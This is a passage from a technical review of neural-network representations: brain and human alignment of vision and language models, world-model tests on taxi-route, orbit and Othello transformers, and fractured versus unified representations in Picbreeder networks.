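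To compare a network with a brain, researchers ranked pairs of images by how different the network's responses to them were, did the same for the brain, and correlated the two rankings. This involves no fitting. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched higher visual areas in people and macaques at least as well as networks trained on 1,000. They also agreed more closely with people's judgements of which objects are alike than any other model tested. A label from eight classes supplies at most three bits of information per image, compared with about ten for 1,000 classes.

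Only some broad labels worked. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels matched the brain less well than an untrained network did. The useful labels came from networks that had already learned a lot about objects, although hand-made categories gave similar results. In macaque V1, the untrained network matched best.

Merging labels can help when the fidelity objective is to match people's sense of which objects are alike. It looked harmful in Hui and colleagues' experiments on neural collapse, where the fidelity objective was to tell similar classes apart.

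### Robust networks and human categories

Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training counters this by including such altered images in the training data. The evidence is mixed on whether it also makes networks more humanlike.

*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained network predicts V1 and V2 better than an ordinarily trained one. A network in which each layer had its own training objective did about as well as the adversarially trained one, and it beat the ordinarily trained one in all three areas tested. In Linsley and colleagues' 2025 paper, the network whose importance maps agreed best with people's was also adversarially trained. However, Linsley and colleagues' 2023 study found no benefit in IT, and Qian and colleagues found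 that adversarially trained networks agreed more with one another but less with monkeys.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks draw category boundaries where people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

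Each classifier was tested on pictures made to set it against another. It predicted people's choices with 48.6 to 51.3% accuracy, while the majority choice of other people predicted them with 85.0 to 86.8% accuracy. The design of the test fixes the average for the four classifiers at about 50%, because when two of them disagree about a picture, a person's choice must match exactly one. But no classifier did much better than the others. One that shared people's boundaries would have scored close to 85% and pushed the others below 50%.

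The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to create the pictures, are a better guide to the size of the gap. On average, these classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### Networks fitted to people instead of the task

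A controlled comparison needs two networks that differ only in what they train on. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with data from an online game. Players see a group of birds and must quickly indicate which way the central bird is facing. They are slower and less accurate when the surrounding birds, the flankers, face a different way. Psychologists call this a congruency effect.

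The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 75 experienced players. A network turns each picture into four rates, one for each possible direction. Evidence for each direction builds up at its rate, with some randomness, and the first to reach a threshold determines both the answer and the response time. Training adjusted the whole model to make the player's choices, including errors, and response times likely. For each player, the researchers also trained a second network with the same design on the same pictures, but with the correct direction as the label.

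On new pictures, the fitted models reproduced the differences between players. The correlation between models and players was 0.99 for average response time, 0.91 for accuracy and 0.92 for the loss of accuracy caused by flankers. The models failed in one respect, because they made more errors when they answered slowly, while people made more when they answered quickly.

Flankers did not reduce the task-trained networks' accuracy, though the networks were somewhat less confident when the flanking birds conflicted with the target. This is better performance on the task, but the networks fail as models of a person because flankers do make people less accurate.

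The two kinds of network also differed internally. In the last two convolutional layers, just before the final layer, activity representing the central bird's direction varied along fewer dimensions in the task-trained networks. More of their units responded to a single direction, and the birds' layout was harder to decode. They also kept the directions of the central bird and the flankers more separate. A linear classifier could recover the flankers' direction about equally well from both kinds of network, so the task-trained networks still represented it, but in a form that rarely affected their answers. Among the fitted models, too, flankers reduced accuracy less in those that separated the two directions more.

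The task-trained networks may never have had the more complex code found in the fitted networks. The two kinds of model also differ in their final stages, because only the fitted ones simulate the build-up of evidence. The fitted networks' code explains people's behaviour better, but Jaffe and colleagues did not compare either kind of model with brain recordings, so that code is not necessarily closer to what happens in people's brains.

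### Why hard tasks might force agreement

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the original match between networks and brains was to be expected. An easy task has many solutions but a hard one has few, so two systems that solve a hard task efficiently should resemble each other. They prove versions of this for artificial networks, using two definitions of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one layer's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

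The first theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units that the task really uses must match one to one in the earlier layer. A common type of unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its response has a bend at zero. A linear map cannot create a bend or remove one. If the next layers also agree up to a linear map, the bends in both networks must therefore fall in the same places, and each bend identifies a unit. The share of units that match is at least

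m/d,

where m is the smallest number of units in that layer with which any network of the same general design could solve the task, and d is the number of units the layer has. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 800, at least 80% must match.

The second theorem assumes only weak alignment at the last layer. If the two networks had different units in the layer before, the nonlinear step would almost always produce different outputs. Since the outputs agree, the units must match, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The exceptions make up a negligible fraction of all possible weights. Approximate versions of both theorems cover networks that agree only roughly.

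The theorems assume that the networks contain no redundant units and that training does not lead them to one of the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether these assumptions hold for networks and for brains. They suspect that large trained networks use many of their units, and that evolution favours brains without waste because they use less energy.

A more important limit for the dispute over ImageNet is that the theory compares two solutions to the same task, and the brain did not evolve to assign 1,000 labels to photographs from the internet. A network may gain its last few points of accuracy from backgrounds and watermarks, which help with the labels but not with whatever the visual system does. More accurate networks could then resemble one another while becoming less like the brain. Qian and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because pairs of networks agreed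 about as well as the two monkeys did, while networks and monkeys agreed less. So if networks matched the brain less well as their ImageNet accuracy rose, that would not refute contravariance, but the theory does not imply that better scores on a human-made benchmark will lead to better models of the brain.

### Adding and removing the match in language models

Specialising a language model can make it better at predicting brain activity, at least in some regions. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made six versions of each of three models, specialised for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social or abstract content. They specialised the models either by fine-tuning on suitable text or by adding an instruction to the prompt. For each domain, they then ranked the six versions by how well they predicted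 activity in the associated brain regions while people read or listened to language.

The matching specialist ranked above chance on average in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly above chance in 12. With one prompted model, it came first or second in every region. Specialising in something unrelated, such as writing style, did not have this effect. Prediction averaged over the whole brain hardly changed, so an overall score would not have shown the improvement. Because prompting does not change the weights, the relevant information must already have been available to the model.

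Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, removed information about brain activity from BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They attached a head to each model and trained it to predict brain scans of people reading the same text. The head learned from its gradient as usual, but the researchers reversed that gradient before passing it back to the language model, so the model learned representations that made the scans harder to predict. The ordinary language-modelling loss preserved the model's ability to predict words. Control models went through the same procedure with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

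Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs in which the treated model predicted brain activity significantly worse than its control but predicted words about equally well. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' representations for more than 200 language tasks. The treated models did worse overall, most clearly on meaning and grammar. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance on one set of scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the procedure had removed less. By contrast, models fine-tuned to predict the scans more accurately scored higher than the other fine-tuned models in every area of language.

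Merlin and Toneva conclude that models need alignment with the brain to be competent with language. A more cautious interpretation is that brain activity during reading reflects grammar and meaning, so removing the information that predicts brain scans from a model also removes some information about grammar and meaning.

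## Sequence predictors and the world behind the sequence

A sequence predictor is a network trained to predict the next item in a series, such as the next word of a text, the next turn of a taxi or the next position of a planet. Predicting that item is the proxy objective. The fidelity objective is to model whatever generates the series, and researchers call such a model a world model. A world model for taxi turns would capture the street map, and one for planets would capture the law of gravity. Researchers can choose sequences whose source they know exactly and check how much of it the network has captured. They can't do this when comparing a network with the brain, because nobody has a complete description of the brain.

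### Good directions, incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and a marker for arrival. The training data did not include the map. They made three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

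The models did very well by the usual measures. Their routes between new pairs of intersections were valid 96 to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer more than 90% of the time.

But getting the next step right can require very little knowledge of the world. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, and its failure to track the board shows only many moves later.

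Their test therefore checks further ahead in the sequence. It uses a result about formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then checks that the model gives every step of each continuation a probability above 1% after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects even one continuation. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the correct route only. Precision is the share of the differences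 in the model's output that match real differences between the states.

The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
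| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

All three models predicted legal next turns almost 100% of the time. When the compression test checked only one step ahead, the random-walk model scored 100% instead of 50%. For the shortest-route model, changing one turn in a hundred cut valid routes from 99% to 69%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they introduced errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's mistakes were more than occasional slips on top of a correct map.

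### What the random-walk model had learned

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely faithful map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the model's internal activity at each intersection and used the averages to locate the taxi on new rides. The method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. Linear probes could also predict which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy.

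The model uses this information. The researchers edited its activity to replace the taxi's position with another position next to the destination. For 94% of intersections, the model's next turn was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the model stores positions. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the model's activity. If the signal for the correct intersection is weak, the signal for another can interfere, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These cases make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the rides in the map-drawing test, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves in that test.

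Strengthening the correct position signal raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69. It also raised success from 63% to 72% in a harder detour test, which forced the model to take its least likely legal turns. Weak position signals therefore explain only some of the failure. The compression test also partly measures how hard the continuations are. In all 94 failing pairs they examined, the researchers could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activity after both routes.

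The models trained on shortest routes had much less of a map. The same method reached 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17% in the model with simulated traffic. Vafa and colleagues' probe had decoded the position correctly 91% of the time in the shortest-route model, so the decoding method probably explains part of this gap. However, probes for where each turn leads were also only 24% and 12% accurate. Both models did represent the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns, which may be most of what a short, efficient route requires.

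### The inductive bias probe

A world model should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning a model on very little data and examining how it generalises. Many functions fit a small dataset, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. If a model has learned that the world consists of certain states, it should tend to learn functions that depend only on those states.

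For a world with a finite number of states, the probe works as follows.

1. Specify the postulated world as a function φ that gives the state φ(x) for each input x.
2. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random, and label a small set of inputs with their states' values.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset, D, and record its answers m_D(x) for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many random datasets, starting from the original model each time.
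5. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

The two scores are

R-IB = E[1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

where 1(…) is 1 if the answers are equal and 0 if not, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often inputs in the same state get the same answer. D-IB measures how often inputs in different states get different answers.

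Suppose inputs p and q lead to state A, while r and s lead to state B. There are four ways to label two states, and the fine-tuned models answer as follows.

| Labels of A and B | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only mistake is the answer for q in the third row. Each row has two same-state pairs, and 7 of the 8 get equal answers, so R-IB is 0.875. Each row also has four different-state pairs, and 10 of the 16 get different answers, so D-IB is 0.625.

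A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because two random labels agree half the time. A model that always gave the same answer would score 1 and 0, and one that guessed randomly would score 0.5 on both. A high D-IB therefore means little without a high R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Accurate orbits and no law of gravity

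For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new systems were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, the next position depends on a state made up of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these vary continuously, the researchers used a version of the probe that measures how similar the answers are instead of checking whether they are equal. They fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets, each labelled with a simple function of the state. The fine-tuned models often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

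The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. Given the true force at 1% of the points on the planets' orbits in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. On a larger set of systems, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to describe the model's predicted forces. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple nearest-neighbour method that used the true state, the search found the correct law all five times.

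These formulas support the safer conclusion that the fine-tuned model's predictions did not follow Newton's law. They do not show that the transformer contains five strange laws of physics, because a formula search has to return a formula even when no short one fits.

### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two worlds with a finite number of states. In the lattice world, an agent on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each game is recorded as a list of the squares they chose. The table compares networks pretrained to predict the next move with networks fine-tuned from random weights. LSTMs, an older kind of network, carry a fixed-size memory from step to step, while transformers can access the whole sequence.

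| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both pretrained networks chose legal Othello moves more than 99% of the time. But pretraining did not raise the transformer's R-IB, and it lowered its D-IB.

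Much of the confusion was between boards that allow the same next moves. The pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of such boards and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, the networks often predicted a wrong board that still had the right legal moves.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why this happens. Predicting the next move directly trains the network to represent the squares that affect which moves are legal. The network is trained to represent other squares only indirectly, either because later predictions draw on the current position or because the network uses the same weights at every move. In the paper's experiments, the total push towards representing a square was between 12 and 19 (on the paper's scale)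 for squares that affected the next move, and between 4 and 10 for the others. Linear probes were also less accurate for the other squares.

The information may still be present. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on another Othello transformer reads the state of each square with 99% accuracy if it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

Pretraining also helped a great deal when the new task was a natural function of the board. A transformer trained from scratch to predict which colour had more discs was 75% accurate, and a pretrained one was 96% accurate. Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network on three such tasks, and pretraining helped in every case. The probe used arbitrary labels, 100 examples at a time, and a narrow set of openings that reordered the same ten moves. Its low scores are evidence that the network does not group games by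 board by default, but the network had still learned a lot about the board.

### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how its coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own vector, with random starting values. Neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn which are close together.

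It learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from its vector had an R² of 0.86, which is too coarse to calculate distances reliably. In small experiments on waves, the error in this learned scale followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^−1.15 V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality.

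Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but small errors then build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, and simulated planets soon fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training. For every amount of training data tested, networks trained this way with the best noise level were more accurate than networks that used bins.

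The networks still did not represent force precisely until the researchers shortened the context, the number of past positions the networks could use for each prediction. The researchers used linear probes to look for force and for the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse.

| Context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

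With a long context, the network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits. With two positions, it can use a step-by-step version of Newton's law:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − GM(Δt)² × current / r³.

Positions are measured from the sun, r is the planet's current distance from the sun, Δt is the time step, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull.

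Two positions are enough only because Liu and colleagues kept GM at 1 in every system. In the original experiment the sun's mass varied, and a network would need a third position to measure how much the path bends and so infer the mass. Fixing GM also makes the force easier to represent, because it then depends only on position. The evidence comes from linear probes, so it does not establish that the two-position network would generalise according to Newton's law after fine-tuning.

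The longer context made predictions over many steps more accurate, but the network that used it represented force less well. That is a loss if the fidelity objective is Newton's law, though an ellipse is also a correct description of an orbit.

### Whether the objective is to blame

Unlike an incomplete reward, next-step prediction does not leave out part of the world. Vafa and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that a model that correctly identifies the legal next steps after every possible sequence must also accept exactly the same longer sequences as the true world. In practice, models are only nearly right, and mostly on sequences like their training data. The theorem also concerns only a model's outputs, so it does not settle whether the network represents an ellipse or a force internally.

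The choice of data made the largest difference in the taxi experiments. The random-walk model and the model for routes with traffic had the same design, objective and size (1.5 billion parameters), but only the random-walk model developed a good map. It also trained on almost three times as much data, so the variety of its data may not fully explain the difference. Othello models showed a similar contrast on the 2024 compression test, where a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. With 10% random detours, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic model completed 97%.

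Changing the objective helps too, but less. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look up any earlier item, so training puts little pressure on it to summarise the past in a compact state. They added a loss that trains the network to make its next internal state predictable from the current state and the next item. On the random-walk taxi data, this raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and, with 75% detours, raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. Training the network to predict several turns ahead improved its handling of detours just as much, but compression was 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that a related method improved the handling of detours, in models trained on shortest routes.

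The variety of tasks also matters. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities without giving them the coordinates. Networks trained on different kinds of question, such as distances or angles, arranged the cities differently. Training each network on two or three kinds made their representations much more similar, even when the networks had no kind of question in common. This fits the contravariance idea that harder demands leave fewer solutions.

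A network trained to predict sequences can learn a poor world model, but the objective does not force it to. Its training data and design largely determine what it learns.

### Never learned or destroyed

If a network lacks a structure, the structure may never have formed, or it may have formed and then disappeared during later training. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with measurements from an earlier stage. They know that the language models lost old skills after supervised fine-tuning because they had tested those skills beforehand.

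The taxi, orbit and Othello networks started from random weights, so they had no world model to lose. The available evidence also suggests that they didn't build one during training and then lose it. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training. It first learned which turns were legal and which way the destination lay, and then became better at telling individual intersections apart. In Park's networks, the arrangement of the cities hardly changed after roughly the first 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving.

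The transformer's D-IB on Othello fell because it separated different boards less well after pretraining than before. The untrained network had no knowledge of Othello to lose. It probably separated boards because random weights turn different move lists into different activity, whether or not the boards match. Pretraining reduced that arbitrary separation while making the network much better at tasks that depend on the board.

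Liu and colleagues' wave experiments do include a real case in which training destroyed something the network had learned. With only 10,000 training tokens, the learned scale of positions improved at first and then got worse as the network overfitted, so stopping earlier would have preserved it.

Early stopping cannot recover a map that never formed, which is mostly the problem with the shortest-route taxi models. They need more varied routes or a different objective. The random-walk model has a third problem. It learned the map but does not always locate the taxi on it correctly. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training such a model on more long rides that are still far from their destination, where its position signal is weakest.

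## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. No test of their answers can tell them apart, including the tests that revealed incoherent maps in the taxi models. The difference matters only when someone examines the hidden units or changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of such networks that were small enough for a person to see everything each hidden unit does.

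### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents and received altered offspring. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. The site set no target, but over many generations people turned abstract blobs into skulls, butterflies and apples.

A separate small network draws each picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of what the network does. Each hidden unit also outputs one number per pixel, so shading the pixels by that number shows the unit's entire behaviour as an image. For example, a unit that applies a bell curve to x produces a symmetrical vertical band. A language model has far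 too many possible inputs for anyone to record its behaviour completely in this way.

Breeding changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a unit or a connection, so later features build on earlier ones.

### Two skulls

Kumar, Clune and colleagues took the network that generates a bred picture of a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network that does the same computation. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original.

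The hidden units look very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks of fine detail, and the two sides do not match until the output layer. The trained butterfly network likewise builds the left and right wings separately. The bred apple network represents the stem and the body in separate units and combines them later, but its trained copy mixes them with each other and with the background.

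The researchers also gradually varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each step. In the bred skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the bred apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Varying a weight in the trained skull usually distorts the face and breaks its symmetry. In the trained apple, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

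Kumar, Clune and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. They call it entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

The function |x| shows what fracture means. These two formulas give the same answer for every x when k, p and q are all 1:

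unified: y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

fractured: y = p × max(0, x) + q × max(0, −x)

Halving k halves the slope on both sides, so the function stays symmetric. Halving p changes only the right side, so keeping the symmetry would mean changing q as well. The second formula stores the slope twice, but it isn't entangled, because p and q control separate sides.

The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to develop fractured and entangled representations. The hypothesis applies to more than gradient descent. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters. The bred skull's ancestors became symmetric long before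 they looked like a face, and later generations inherited the symmetry, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the finished skull from the start. On this account, the trained network never had a unified representation for training to destroy.

### What happens when the weights change

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference in internal structure has consequences. They fine-tuned networks on one region of a picture, gradually changing the target to a variant, such as a skull with an open mouth, and then back to the original. They repeated this cycle 30 times and measured how well each network still drew the rest of the original picture, which it had not been fine-tuned on.

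The bred networks forgot less than the trained ones on all four variants, even though the researchers had searched for the depth, width and optimiser that worked best for the trained networks. Both kinds of network forgot badly in a control that used a skull with an X painted over one side, a change unrelated to how the bred network is organised. A unified representation therefore helps only if the new training suits its organisation. The size of each change also matters. A hand-built network for |x| kept its symmetry when the researchers changed the slope from 1 to 0.25 in five or more stages, but forgot more when they changed it in one jump.

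The test could have favoured the bred networks, because the variants came from sweeping one of their own weights. However, in the open-mouth task that weight was not among those that changed most during fine-tuning. The bred skull network also forgot less when an image-editing model supplied the targets (a different open mouth and a smaller nose), although not every target the researchers tried worked equally well. When they added spare units to the bred networks without changing the pictures, the networks forgot more with each increase in the number of units.

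### Why the task does not settle the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of solutions for a simple kind of network, a two-layer linear network. It computes

output = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and W₁x is the hidden activity. The output depends only on the product of the two matrices, so very different hidden layers can produce it.

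In the earlier example, the input is two independent numbers, a and b, with variances of 1 and 4, and the task is to report a. Both of these networks do this perfectly.

| Network | Hidden units | Output | Hidden activity for (1, 2) | Hidden activity for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a and 0 | first unit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | a + b and b | first unit minus second | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |

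In network A, inputs with the same answer have the same hidden activity, but in network B, two such inputs have nearly opposite activity. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine which inputs have similar hidden activity, as in A, and task-agnostic if the similarities depend on the particular weights, as in B.

The freedom is considerable. In one example, the researchers chose weights that arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task. They did something similar in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, and the predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. (Contravariance theory, which predicts that networks solving a hard task will agree, assumes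 that they have no redundant units.)

Braun and colleagues prove that these linear networks can perform well on new data without a representation that reflects the task. Among all the networks that solve a first dataset as well as possible, they identify those with the lowest error on a second. That condition restricts only the product W₂W₁, so the hidden layer can be task-agnostic or task-specific. Robustness to input noise also depends only on the product, so it doesn't favour task-specific representations either.

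Noise in the weights does favour task-specific representations. The expected squared error from random changes to W₂ is proportional to the average squared hidden activity, which is 1 in network A and 9 in network B. For changes to W₁, it is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in W₂, which is 1 in A and 2 in B. Minimising the size of the weights, which is roughly what weight decay encourages, also leads to them.

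This helps explain the Picbreeder results, since sweeping a weight and fine-tuning a network both change weights. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) similarly argues, without experiments, that fitting observations does not determine a model's internal mechanisms. Models that agree on every observation may therefore respond differently when someone edits those mechanisms.

But network A is tidy because it has deleted b, which network B keeps. Pressure towards small weights may therefore make a representation more robust for its own task but less useful for others.

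### A learned penalty for irregular activity

In November 2026, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, proposed a way to push gradient descent towards more regular representations. They train a second network, an autoencoder, alongside the main one. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. In the butterfly experiment, its input is the image drawn by one hidden unit, which has 65,536 pixels, and it must compress this image into two numbers. The main network's loss is

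loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main network can lower the penalty by making its units' images easier to compress, and simple, symmetric patterns should be easier to compress than arbitrary patchworks. The method rescales each image to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so shrinking the activity doesn't help.

At each step, the main network trains while the autoencoder's weights stay fixed, and then the autoencoder trains separately. If the autoencoder trained on everything, it would adapt to the irregular patterns and put less pressure on the main network, so it trains only on what it already reconstructs best. In one butterfly experiment, this was a quarter of the pixels in each unit's image. Another version of the method compresses a whole layer's activity for one input at a time, which is more practical when there are many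 possible inputs.

In the successful butterfly networks, more of the hidden units were symmetric and showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. Results varied with the random starting weights. The two networks the paper presents drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than a network trained without the penalty, and one of them had many redundant units. Redundancy is part of what Kumar, Clune and colleagues mean by fracture, so regular activity does not guarantee a unified representation.

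The researchers then measured generalisation on division modulo 97. Here x divided by y is the number z for which y × z leaves the remainder x when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98. They trained a small transformer on half the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Transformers memorise the training problems quickly but may solve new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. All eight runs reached 99% unless the table gives another number.

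| Penalty applied to | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs) |
| Attention weights together, per problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| Each hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs) | no median (1 of 8 runs) |
| Hidden units together, per problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

Attention weights determine how much the transformer draws on each position in its input. The best penalty made attention more regular, which reduced the number of steps the transformer needed by a factor of about 12 with weight decay and 114 without it. The penalty on individual hidden units, which is the closest to the Picbreeder idea, only halved the steps with weight decay and usually prevented generalisation without it.

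An untrained autoencoder with random weights also helped in some versions. Applied to attention weights one problem at a time, it cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, compared with 13,000 for the trained one, so some of the benefit seems to come from any pressure to vary in only a few ways. The gains are measured in steps rather than computing time, and each step takes more computation because the autoencoder has to run and train as well. The fastest version needs a fixed place for every possible problem, so in its present form it could not work on a language model.

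These results are compatible with Braun and colleagues' theorem, which describes the representations a network can have while still performing well. The penalty changes which solution training reaches and how soon. The results support the fracture hypothesis only indirectly, because the researchers did not measure whether the faster transformers were more unified.

### How much this shows about larger models

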